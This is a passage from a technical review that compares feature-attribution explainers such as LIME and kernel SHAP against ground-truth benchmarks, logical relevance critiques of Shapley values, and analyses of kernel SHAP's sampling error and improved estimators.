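| 16 + 16 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.133 | 0.092 |
| 16 + 48 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.080 |

LIME scores higher than kernel SHAP with four features and lower with eight, but with only five formulas per row, this reversal could easily be luck. From 16 features on, both score close to zero, the average for an explainer that points in random directions. ILLUME does better in most rows, but its score also falls to about 0.08 in the last one, no better than the plain logistic regression. At that size the benchmark is too hard for all four methods, so the scores are little help in deciding which is best.

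ILLUME's lead in the smaller tests may come partly from the definition of "correct". It outputs a list of weights, and part of its training pushes those weights towards the slopes of its own surrogate. Without that part, its score with four features drops from 0.588 to 0.503. Kernel SHAP returns contributions, and so does the logistic regression here, because Piaggesi and colleagues multiplied its coefficients by the feature values. They compared all of these outputs directly with a gradient. With four features, the two methods that return contributions score lowest, as the product example suggests. But in that example, exact Shapley values would average zero, and SHAP's scores of 0.303 and 0.350 are well above that. The cancellation is exact only if the formula and data have the right symmetry. It fails for a sum such as a² + a, where the contribution and the slope agree in sign more often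 than not.

If the library's default settings were in use, sampling error can't explain SHAP's first two scores, because the library evaluates every mask when there are four or eight features. With 16 features it evaluates only 2,080 of the 65,536 masks, and SHAP's score falls from 0.350 to 0.030 at this step. This may be a coincidence, since the formulas also change from row to row, but rerunning the 16-feature test with more masks would be an easy way to check.

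For LIME, the last three rows suggest that noise is a large part of the problem. An uninformative feature has a slope of zero, so any weight on it makes the attribution vector longer without bringing it closer to the true slope. If LIME gave the uninformative features as much weight as the informative ones, adding 16 of them would divide its score by √2, from 0.102 to 0.072, and adding 48 would halve it to 0.051. The actual scores are 0.076 and 0.054. For a bounded model, LIME's coefficient on an ignored feature should approach zero as the number of samples grows, so weights of this size most likely mean that even 5,000 samples were too few. Kernel SHAP's score stays at 0.03 in all three rows. This would be expected if it gave ignored features little or no weight, but a score so close to zero is weak evidence of that.

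The formulas may add to the noise. In teex, one term in ten is a quotient on average, so about a third of four-feature formulas contain a division, compared with about four-fifths of sixteen-feature formulas. Dividing by a number near zero produces a very large score, positive on one side of zero and negative on the other. Because teex clips probabilities to between 0 and 1, the predicted probability can jump between those limits where the denominator changes sign. An explainer then has to fit a linear surrogate to flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. If the re-test used classifiers of this kind, its low scores are better evidence of how the explainers handle these functions than of how they handle the smooth curves usually called polynomials.

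### When the explainer sees a trained model

A second objection to SENECA, known as the blame problem, is that a model trained on data labelled by the formula may learn a different boundary from the formula's. Rahnama illustrates this with a logistic regression trained on 1,000 noisy points labelled by 2x₀ − x₁. The ground truth comes from the formula, whatever weights the regression has learned.

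SENECA avoids this as long as the explainer queries the formula itself. teex's developers note that the method was originally a way to generate transparent classifiers, not datasets. Piaggesi and colleagues also used it that way in their main test, so training can't have caused the low scores in the table. The objection applies when someone trains a separate model on the generated data and scores explanations of that model against the formula's gradient. This is easy to do by accident because teex returns the data, labels and ground-truth explanations together.

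In an earlier benchmark, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested LIME on trained neural networks. Their paper, *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, proposes representing the correct explanation with what they call canonical equations. They built three datasets from such equations and trained the networks on them.

The smallest dataset, Loan, has 54 applicants and three features with four possible values each: job condition x₁, credit score x₂ and debt ratio x₃. Applicants with a job get the score 8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4, and the lender accepts anyone with 32 or more. For applicants without a job, the formula is 3x₂³ + x₃⁴ + 12. The plus sign before the debt term is probably a misprint, because it would give an unemployed applicant with the worst credit score and the highest debt ratio 93 points, enough to be accepted. The other two datasets, Time and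 Distance, contain 504,000 and 2.6 million cases from equations for the energy used in travel. One equation multiplies travel time by speed and fuel economy. The classes are different variations of the same equation, so the equation doesn't directly give the boundary between the classes.

The networks correctly classified all the Loan cases, 96 or 97 per cent of the Time cases and 82 per cent of the Distance cases. To be fair to LIME, Amiri and colleagues explained only inputs that the networks had classified correctly. This doesn't rule out the second objection, because a network can give the right class at a point and still have the wrong slope there. Fitting all 54 loan applicants also doesn't determine the network's output between them, where many of LIME's samples may fall.

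Amiri and colleagues got their ground truth by fitting LIME's own ridge regression to the generated data points most similar to each input, not by taking a gradient of the equation. The test therefore measures whether LIME's altered inputs produce the same linear fit as points from the dataset. On the Loan dataset, LIME scored 0.32 for putting the right feature in second place and 0.179 for putting all three features in the right order. If these scores are proportions, they are about what random guessing would give, since a random order has a 1/3 chance of getting second place right and a 1/6 chance of getting the whole order right. But the second-place score on the Distance dataset is 2.88, which can't be a proportion, so the units are unclear. Measured by Euclidean distance, LIME came closest to the ground truth on Distance, the dataset with the least accurate network, but that comparison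 isn't reliable because they rescaled the distances separately for each dataset.

*ECSEL* (2026) allows a more direct comparison between formulas and trained networks. It introduces a classifier that learns a signomial, which is a sum of terms that each multiply powers of the features, where the exponents can be fractional or negative. Because the classifier is a formula, its local sensitivity to each feature can be calculated exactly. LIME's explanations of the signomial classifier agreed strongly with these exact values. Its explanations of neural networks agreed with them less well, but this isn't evidence against LIME, because the networks may respond to the features differently from the formula.

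LIME's feature rankings for one input near a network's boundary also differed between five random seeds, with an average correlation of 0.785. This does count against LIME, because the network and the input were the same each time. The five rankings correlated at only 0.46 to 0.66 with the signomial classifier's global ranking, but the second objection applies again here, and a ranking for the whole dataset needn't hold at one input.

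An extra experiment by Piaggesi and colleagues has both of these problems. They trained boosted tree ensembles on three synthetic datasets with four features and scored explanations against a fixed list of importances, such as (4, 2, 1, 0), for every input. LIME's similarity was about 0.99 on one dataset, around 0.25 on another and 0.000 on the third. It did well on the dataset where a logistic regression could reproduce about 97 per cent of the ensembles' labels, so the boundary there was probably almost flat. (The SHAP scores in this experiment come from the version for trees.)

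A fixed list of feature importances can't be right for every input when the boundary curves. Rahnama criticises another synthetic dataset, Orange Skin, for this reason. Its rule depends on the sum of squares of four features, and the boundary is a sphere of radius 2 around the origin. The ground truth lists the four features as equally important for every input. But for the input (1.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the shortest way to the boundary is straight outwards, and the gradient there gives the first feature 19 times the weight of each of the others. An explainer that returned this gradient would have a similarity of only 0.58 with the fixed list, but would correctly score 1 under SENECA.

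## Logical functions, where a feature's relevance can be proved

The slope at the nearest boundary point depends on the features' units, and it can jump between two nearly identical inputs. Logical functions avoid both problems because their features are either true or false, written as 1 and 0, so there are no units or slopes. A function of a few such features also has few enough inputs that one can list them all and prove which features matter to a prediction.

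### Sufficient sets

The function "p or not q" returns 1 unless p is 0 and q is 1, so it returns 1 when both are 1. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if their values alone determine it. For this input, {p} is sufficient because the output is 1 whenever p is 1. The set {q} is not sufficient, because the output still depends on p when q is 1. The set {p, q} is sufficient only because it contains p.

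A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when it loses any of its features. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. So at (1, 1) only p is relevant. At (0, 0) the output is also 1, but this time because q is 0, so only q is relevant. (SENECA's rule-based classifiers use a related ground truth, the rule that the input satisfies.)

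The relevant features can also be found by asking what would have to change to flip the prediction. They are exactly the features that appear in the smallest groups that could flip it if they were free to change. Relevance is therefore a standard based on the decision boundary as seen from one input. At (1, 1), for example, changing p flips the output but changing q doesn't.

Exact Shapley values, by contrast, give the irrelevant feature q a third of the weight of the relevant feature p. With all four inputs as background data, the average output is 0.75. Keeping p at 1 raises it to 1, keeping q at 1 lowers it to 0.5, and keeping both gives 1. So p contributes 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, which averages to 0.375. The contributions of q are −0.25 and 0, which average to −0.125. This calculation counts every mask, so q's weight is not due to estimation error.

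LIME also gives q some weight. If the user declares the features categorical, LIME draws each value at random and codes it as 1 if it matches the input. With the default kernel width and many samples, the coefficients are 0.61 for p and −0.39 for q.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or returns 1 if exactly one of its two features, a and b, is 1, so it returns 0 at (1, 1). Neither value alone determines this output, so the only sufficient set is {a, b} and both features are relevant. The average output is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 when one feature is known and falls to 0 when both are, so each feature has a Shapley value of −0.25.

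LIME's answer depends on its weights. Let w be the factor by which one mismatch reduces a sample's weight, so that the two corners next to the input have weight w and the far corner, (0, 0), has weight w². With many samples and a negligible ridge penalty, both coefficients are

β = −(1 − w) / (1 + w).

With equal weights, w is 1 and both coefficients are 0, which wrongly implies that neither feature matters. At the default width, both are −0.22. As the far corner's weight approaches 0, they approach −1, which correctly reflects that changing either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1. But the surrogate's output at the far corner then approaches 2, while the function returns 0 there.

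None of these lists shows that the effect of a depends on b. The additive function 1 − (a + b)/2 has the same average as exclusive-or (0.5), the same output at (1, 1) (0) and the same Shapley values (−0.25 each), so the two functions get the same explanation. But changing both features raises the additive function to 1 and leaves exclusive-or at 0. A user who relied on the attributions to predict the effect of changing both would be right about only one of the functions.

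### The argument against Shapley scores

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang use cases like "p or not q" to argue against explaining predictions with Shapley values at all. They reason that an importance score should not rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Exact Shapley values sometimes do, so approximating them offers no guarantee of avoiding this error.

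Their main example is a decision tree with four features. It returns 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and otherwise returns 0. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0. Keeping x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees this output, whatever x₁ is. If any of the three is free to change, it can become 1 and flip the output. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₂, x₃, x₄}, and x₁ is irrelevant.

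The function returns 1 on three of its 16 inputs, all with x₁ = 0, so learning that x₁ is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Depending on whether x₁ is revealed first, second, third or last, it adds 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 or 0, and its Shapley value is the mean of these, 0.172. The other three features get −0.120 each, so x₁ has the largest score even though it is irrelevant.

A user who wants to know why the output is 0 could look only at the negative scores, which belong to the three relevant features. Marques-Silva and Huang object that x₁ plays no part in producing the 0 or in changing it, so its score can't be informative about either. They also found functions where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one of the same sign.

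To see how common these problems are, they checked every function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that always return the same value. This gave 65,534 functions with 16 inputs each, or 1,048,544 predictions. They report the share of functions with a problem on at least one input. The last column is their counts divided by the total number of predictions.

| Problem | Functions affected | Predictions affected |
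|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The 62 per cent in the second row corresponds to only one prediction in ten. The worst case, in the last row, affects about one prediction in 630. The enumeration counts every possible truth table equally, and most of these look random. Trained classifiers tend to be more regular, so neither column measures how often the problem occurs in practice.

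The problem also occurs in larger functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score and a relevant feature gets a score of zero.

A regression tree in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows how a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. The tree returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it returns 1.5 if x₂ is 1 and −0.5 if x₂ is 0. At the input (1, 1), only x₁ is relevant, because the output can't change unless x₁ does. The average output is 0.75, and it rises to 1 once x₁ is known, so x₁ contributes 0.25 if it is considered first. If x₂ is considered first, the average becomes 1.25, and then learning x₁ lowers it to 1, a contribution of −0.25.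 The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two contributions, which is 0, while the Shapley value of x₂ is 0.25.

This also happens when features and outputs vary continuously. Létoffé and colleagues give a family of functions with two real-valued features and a parameter α. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output, and the slope in x₂ is zero. Working out the averages for positive α gives Shapley values of 0 for x₁ and α for x₂, so the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large.

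### Replacing the average with a proof

The theorem that makes Shapley values unique holds for any v(S). The critics attribute the problem to the choice of v, and their later work replaces it. In the version Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if the set S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same school, showed that a feature is relevant exactly when adding it to some set changes this value. A feature's new score is therefore zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

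The next table compares the methods at the input (1, 1). It adds plain "or", which returns 1 if at least one feature is 1.

| Function and feature | Relevant? | Exact Shapley value | LIME, default width | LIME, width near zero | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "p or not q": p | Yes | 0.375 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| "p or not q": q | No | −0.125 | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or: either feature | Yes | −0.25 | −0.22 | −1 | 0.5 |
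| "Or": either feature | Yes | 0.125 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a very narrow kernel, and again ignoring the ridge penalty, LIME's coefficient becomes the effect of changing one feature alone. Changing an irrelevant feature alone never flips the prediction, so in this limit LIME gives irrelevant features zero. But it can give relevant ones zero too, as it does for "or", where both features would have to change to flip the prediction. The sufficiency score is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones.

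The new score has no sign, so it doesn't show which way a value pushes the output. It is also hard to compute, because proving that a set is sufficient means ruling out every exception. For some types of model, a program with access to the model's structure can do this quickly. For a black box, the critics' tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. A set passes if every sampled input that shares its values gets the same prediction. If few sampled inputs share those values, as is likely with real-valued features in an ordinary dataset, a set can pass even though exceptions exist outside the sample.

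Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and the SHAP library on 11 datasets, giving nuSHAP the samples that SHAP had drawn. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 that emphasises the top few features. The overlap averaged 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data, between 0.3 and 0.4 for a logistic regression on the Adult census data, and zero for a neural network on handwritten digits. None of these runs used kernel SHAP. The runs on logistic regressions and decision trees used the library's exact method, so sampling error in SHAP can't explain the low overlap on Adult. These figures only measure how far two definitions differ in practice, and low overlap counts as an error by SHAP only if one already accepts relevance as the standard.

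Critics now distinguish more carefully between the definition and the software. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses separate names for the theoretical scores and for the estimates that the SHAP tool returns. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) adds the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that weights all subsets equally, as a further alternative. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests that measures it developed for database queries could also avoid SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

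### What the disputed scores measure

A defender of Shapley values can accept all these proofs and still reject the conclusion. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), which isn't a reply to the critics, gives the usual definition of v(S) as an average output, which doesn't refer to sufficiency.

On this reading, the score for q in "p or not q" is correct. Learning that q is 1 lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5 if p is unknown, and changes nothing if p is already known to be 1. The score is the average of these two changes, −0.25 and 0, which is −0.125. A score of zero would leave out q's effect on the average output. The same goes for x₁ in the decision tree, where the output can be 1 only if x₁ = 0.

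Marques-Silva and Huang quote an early claim about Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The claim is true of exact Shapley values if "no influence" means that the feature never changes any of the averages. It is false only under Marques-Silva and Huang's definition, where "no influence" means that the feature is irrelevant at the one input being explained.

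Relevance can mislead as well, because it is all or nothing. Suppose a lender approves applicants who meet a condition p and at least one of ten other conditions. For an applicant who meets all eleven, every condition is relevant. Yet p alone secures approval in 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of the others. The exact Shapley values are about 0.5 for p and 0.00005 for each of the others, which is a better guide than a list of eleven relevant features. (The sufficiency score does grade them, at 0.91 for p and 0.009 for each of the rest.)

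The reply is a convincing defense of the definition, but not of how people read the scores. In the regression tree, x₁ gets a score of 0, which is the correct average of +0.25 and −0.25. A feature that the model never uses would also get 0, and a user can't tell the two apart. The critics are right that even exact Shapley values can put the features in the wrong order for anyone who wants to know what would flip the decision.

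Létoffé and colleagues also quote another defence, which grants that SHAP has limitations but points to its wide use and to discoveries published in leading journals. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They also say that the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP should be reassessed. That goes further than their examples prove, because the examples show that errors of this kind are possible but not that any particular study made one.

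### Faulty circuits

Digital circuits provide logical functions that engineers designed for a purpose. Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, took four small circuits with 5 to 14 inputs and made four faulty versions of each by negating one gate. For example, a gate that should return 0 only when both its inputs are 1 would return 1 only then. The black box was an anomaly detector that maps the rows of the original truth table to those of the faulty one. The explainers' task was to identify the inputs responsible for each wrong output.

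The ground truth comes from an idea in voting theory, where a voter has influence if changing their vote would change the result. An algorithm starts at the wrong output and looks, at each gate, for the smallest groups of incoming signals that would change the gate's result if flipped. It follows those signals back until it reaches the circuit's inputs.

In the paper's example, the faulty circuit contains these gates, where "nand" means "not both":

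- z₂ = i₃ nand i₄
- z₃ = z₂ nand i₂
- z₄ = i₅ and z₂
- o₂ = z₄ nand z₃

With all inputs at 0, z₂ and z₃ are 1, z₄ is 0 and o₂ is 1. Flipping z₄ would change o₂, but flipping z₃ wouldn't. Flipping i₅ would change z₄, but flipping z₂ wouldn't. Tracing back from o₂ therefore gives i₅ as the relevant input. The definition of relevance also gives i₅, because i₅ = 0 alone guarantees that o₂ is 1.

The two definitions don't always agree. The circuit "(a and b) or (not a and b)" always returns b, so a is irrelevant at every input. At (1, 1), however, the algorithm follows the first half of the circuit and marks both a and b as relevant. This ground truth depends on the circuit's wiring, which is hidden from an explainer that can only query the circuit. A correct explanation could therefore be scored as wrong wherever a signal splits and its branches meet again.

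The table shows R-precision. If the ground truth names R inputs, this is the share of them among the explainer's top R features.

| Circuit | Inputs | Kernel SHAP | Sampling SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | 5 | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.506 |
| 74182 | 9 | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.450 |
| 74283 | 9 | 0.680 | 0.653 | 0.504 |
| 74181 | 14 | 0.634 | 0.687 | 0.117 |

Sampling SHAP estimates Shapley values from randomly drawn subsets, without kernel SHAP's regression. Both SHAP methods had similar scores, and LIME was significantly worse. Antwarg Friedman and colleagues also took the rank of the first correct input in each ranking and averaged one divided by that rank. Kernel SHAP scored between 0.86 and 0.92, so it usually put a correct input first. This fits the enumeration by Marques-Silva and Huang, where an irrelevant feature rarely had the highest score but far more often outranked at least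 one relevant feature.

For the three larger circuits, the SHAP methods used only 500 samples, so some of their errors may come from sampling. For C17 they used the default number, which should be enough for kernel SHAP to cover every mask. Kernel SHAP still fell a fifth short of a perfect score there, probably because Shapley values differ from this ground truth.

LIME's low scores may be partly due to its settings. The paper describes LIME as drawing values from a normal distribution, which is how the library treats numerical features when binning is off. If the test ran that way, LIME sent values such as 0.37 to a detector built from a truth table of zeros and ones. Declaring the inputs categorical would have avoided this.

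The results with added noise support the same conclusion. Antwarg Friedman and colleagues added two, four or six meaningless inputs and reported a measure that combines accuracy with loss of accuracy. Kernel SHAP's scores hardly fell when converted back to R-precision. LIME's stayed close to 0.5 on C17 but dropped from 0.45 to about 0.01 on the 74182 with four extra inputs. The conversion is approximate because they tuned the background data separately for the two tests. A random ranking would score higher than 0.01, so LIME's drop seems more likely to come from a systematic fault than from sensitivity to noise.

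### Strings from a grammar

Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, wanted a test where the important features change position from one input to the next. They generated strings of symbols from a grammar, a set of rules for building longer strings out of short blocks. A string is positive if generating it used some block-producing rule more than a set number of times, and the symbols that rule produced are the correct explanation.

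In their example, the string 11000000 consists of the blocks 11, 00, 00 and 00. The threshold is two, and the rule for 00 applies three times, so the string is positive. The explanation is its last six symbols. These are a sufficient set within the dataset, since every string there that has them in those positions is also positive. Yalcin and colleagues then checked what share of the correct symbols appeared among an explainer's top k features, with k between 6 and 8.

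They trained random forests on the strings and explained only positive strings that the forest had classified correctly. SHAP was more accurate than LIME throughout:

- by 26 per cent on average for datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 strings,
- by 37 per cent across grammars of different complexity and strings of 20 to 35 symbols,
- by 49 per cent when the alphabet had four symbols instead of two.

These results don't carry over directly to kernel SHAP, because Yalcin and colleagues used TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees, whereas LIME only queried the forests. The blame problem also applies, since the ground truth comes from the grammar and not from the forest. Explanations were more accurate where the forests classified better, with an average correlation of 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME, as one would expect if the forests caused some of the apparent errors.

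The paper also shows how much an explanation depends on the choice of explainer when there is no ground truth. A random forest separated poisonous from edible mushrooms almost perfectly on a well-known dataset, but LIME and SHAP ranked different features as most important for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous ones.

### Fidelity inside a region defined by logic

Logic can also help to check a surrogate when nobody knows the correct attribution. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for this called CLIME, which Marques-Silva worked on. It keeps LIME's yes-or-no codes and linear surrogate, but the user defines the neighbourhood as all codes that satisfy a logical formula, such as "male and without a college degree".

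How well a linear surrogate can match exclusive-or depends on the region. Over all four combinations of a and b, it can get at most three labels right. The formula "a stays at 1" leaves only two combinations, where the function reduces to "not b" and a linear surrogate can match it perfectly.

CLIME defines true fidelity ρ as the share of codes in the region that the surrogate and the black-box model assign to the same class. With many features, the region contains too many codes to list, so CLIME estimates ρ in three steps.

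1. A specialised sampler draws codes from the region with equal or nearly equal probability. Each code's chance may differ from the ideal by at most a known factor.
2. CLIME checks whether fidelity is above a minimum γ that the user sets. If it isn't, the tool reports failure and stops, because the exact value of a very low fidelity hardly matters and would take many samples to find.
3. Otherwise it draws as many further samples as it needs for an estimate ρ̂ that satisfies

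Pr[(1 − ε)ρ ≤ ρ̂ ≤ (1 + ε)ρ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of error δ. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, the check in step 2 takes 294 samples, however many features there are. In a test on 150 formulas, CLIME was on average 7.5 times as fast as a leading tool that gives the same guarantee by counting solutions.

Shrotri and colleagues demonstrated this on random forests that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For men without a college degree, the surrogates had an average fidelity of 0.68. Narrowing the region to the men in this group with no recorded capital gains or losses raised fidelity to 0.98. On data about a bank's marketing calls, restricting the region to clients the bank had never contacted before raised fidelity from 0.89 to 0.98. It also removed three features about earlier contacts from the explanations.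 These features had often appeared there, even though they have the same values for all clients in that region.

A fidelity of 0.98 is less impressive if the forests predict the same class almost everywhere in the region, and they may well predict a low income for nearly every man without a degree or capital gains. Comparing each surrogate with the best constant answer would show whether it does better than always predicting one class.

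The guarantee also applies to LIME's codes, not the original inputs, so the estimate of ρ can be accurate even when binning hides the decision boundary.

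## Models with computable Shapley values, where sampling error can be measured

CLIME's estimate of fidelity comes with a margin of error, but the SHAP library gives none for kernel SHAP's attributions, which are also estimates for any model with more than 11 features. A model with 30 features has 2³⁰ possible masks, or about a billion. By default, the library uses up to 2,108 of them, about two in every million. Each mask requires one call to the model per row of background data, so 2,108 masks with 100 rows require 210,800 calls.

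Measuring kernel SHAP's sampling error requires the exact Shapley values, which can be computed for two kinds of model. If a model has few features, a computer can evaluate every mask. If it is a decision tree or a sum of trees, TreeSHAP computes the exact values, even with 100 features. Kernel SHAP estimates the same values, so any difference is sampling error, whether or not Shapley values describe the model well.

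### A regression on some of the masks

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, analysed the sampled version of the method. It draws n masks at random, each with a probability proportional to its weight in the full regression, and chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/n) Σ (v(∅) + zᵢ·β − v(zᵢ))²,

where zᵢ is the i-th mask and the coefficients must add up to the full difference between the prediction and the background. The weights no longer appear in the formula because the heavier masks turn up more often instead.

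The solution depends on two averages over the sample. The first is how often each pair of features is kept together, and the second is the average of each mask multiplied by the change in score it produces. The first doesn't involve the model, so its true value can be calculated exactly. Covert and Lee built a second estimator that uses this exact value and proved that it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many runs. They could prove only that the original estimator converges to the Shapley values as the sample grows.

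On four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many samples as the original to reach the same error. The reason can be seen when the score is additive, where the original returns the exact answer from any sufficiently varied set of masks because the chance fluctuations in its two averages cancel. The unbiased version replaces one of those averages with its true value, so the fluctuations no longer cancel. In Covert and Lee's test on census data, nearly all of both versions' error was variance between runs, and the original's bias was negligible.

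The variance of the unbiased version falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Covert and Lee proved this rate for the unbiased version and observed it for the original. They propose stopping when the largest standard deviation among the estimated attributions is below a set fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest attribution. A user can forecast from the 1/n rate how many samples this will take. If the ratio is still 5 per cent after 2,000 samples, reaching 1 per cent should take 25 times as many, or 50,000.

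The reference values came from very long runs rather than exact computation. This is good enough for comparing speeds, but it assumes that the long runs converged, which could be checked against exact values.

### Why masks should come in pairs

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling. Whenever the sampler draws a mask, it adds the complement, which keeps exactly the features the first mask dropped. On the same four datasets, the original estimator needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples without pairs as with them, nine times as many on average. The SHAP library also samples in pairs.

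A full explanation of this gain came only in 2026. One can split the score of a set S into two parts, using its complement Sᶜ:

v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(Sᶜ)) / 2 and v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(Sᶜ)) / 2.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use the fact that Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the set function. The even part gives a set of features and its complement the same value, so reversing the order in which features are revealed flips the sign of each feature's contribution to that part. These contributions therefore average to zero over all orders.

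For the score x₁x₂ − 12 at (3, 4), with the background (1, 1), the odd part is −5.5 with both features masked, −0.5 with only x₁ kept, 0.5 with only x₂ kept and 5.5 with both kept. In the odd part, x₁ contributes 5 and x₂ contributes 6 whichever is added first, because the interaction is entirely in the even part.

Pairing each mask with its complement removes the even part from the regression. The squared errors on the two masks add up to one term for the odd part and one for the even part. An additive surrogate with a fixed total can't change its own even part, so its coefficients depend only on the odd term. If no interaction involves more than two features, the odd part is always additive, as in the example, and the fit is exact. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves this case. For a model with 30 features and only pairwise interactions, 29 suitable pairs of masks are enough,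 for a total of 60 queries including the empty and full masks.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extended the result to every model. It proved that paired kernel SHAP returns the same attributions as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features, provided the sample is large enough to fit that bigger regression. The remaining error comes from interactions of three or more features.

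The polynomial tests use formulas from the teex library that combine at most two features per term, so paired kernel SHAP should have no sampling error on their raw scores, even with 16 features. Clipping the scores to probabilities creates interactions among more features, and too few masks could have contributed to SHAP's low result on these tests only through those interactions.

### Leverage scores and what they guarantee

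The sampling probabilities in kernel SHAP are a heuristic. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaced them with leverage scores, which measure how much a single row of data can influence a regression fit. Computing these scores normally requires the whole table, which here has a row for every mask, but Musco and Witter proved that the leverage score of a mask that keeps s of n features is 1/C(n, s).

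All masks of the same size have the same leverage score, and the scores for each size add up to the same total. Leverage SHAP therefore picks a size between 1 and n − 1 with equal probability, where n is the number of features, and then picks a random mask of that size. It corrects for the changed probabilities in the regression. With 30 features, kernel SHAP's probabilities put 26 per cent of the draws on the 60 masks that keep either one feature or 29. Leverage SHAP puts 7 per cent there, which leaves more for the middle sizes. It also samples masks in pairs and avoids drawing the same mask twice.

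The guarantee is that, with a number of queries of order

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ),

the weighted squared error of the estimated surrogate over all masks is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 30 features and ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 3,000, to be multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves open. So the result shows how the cost grows with the number of features, but it doesn't tell a user how many queries to buy.

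A small error in the surrogate's fit is not yet a small error in the attributions. Musco and Witter therefore derive a second bound,

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²,

where φ̂ is the estimate, φ the exact list of Shapley values, and γ measures how badly even the best additive surrogate fits the model. If all masks are available, a poor fit does no harm, as x₁x₂ − 12 showed. From a sample, a poor fit can cost accuracy. In the experiments the error did grow with γ. The bound can be pessimistic, though, because γ also counts the even part of the misfit, which pairing removes.

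Musco and Witter credit Chen and colleagues (2025) with later guarantees for kernel SHAP itself. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, with n features, the usual large-sample formula for the error becomes reliable at sample sizes of order n log⁴ n for kernel SHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP, provided the scores are bounded and the error has its usual scale. For 30 features, these sizes differ by a factor of about 12. Both are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the real gap may be much smaller.

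The next table gives the average relative squared error, ‖φ̂ − φ‖²/‖φ‖², with ten queries per feature. Musco and Witter explained the predictions of boosted tree ensembles and computed the exact values, φ, with TreeSHAP. The basic version of kernel SHAP doesn't sample masks in complementary pairs and can draw the same mask more than once.

| Dataset | Kernel SHAP, basic | Kernel SHAP, SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
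|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Correlated (synthetic) | 0.0471 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
| Independent (synthetic) | 0.0269 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

On the Communities data, which have 101 features, the library's error of 0.0231 means the vector of errors is about 15 per cent as long as the vector of attributions. Leverage SHAP reduces this to 12 per cent. The library's version would need about 230,000 queries instead of 1,010 to reach 1 per cent, by the 1/n rule. Pairing accounts for much of the improvement over the basic version. When Musco and Witter removed pairing from their own method, the error rose by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

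### Estimators with a better surrogate

If sampling error arises because the surrogate fits poorly, a surrogate that fits better should reduce it. Several recent estimators fit a richer function to the sampled masks and compute that function's exact Shapley values.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit boosted trees to the model's outputs on sampled masks. The trees differ somewhat from the model, so the method estimates the Shapley values of the difference by direct sampling and adds them to the trees' Shapley values. To keep the estimate unbiased, it fits the trees on nine-tenths of the masks, computes the correction on the remaining tenth, and does this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time.

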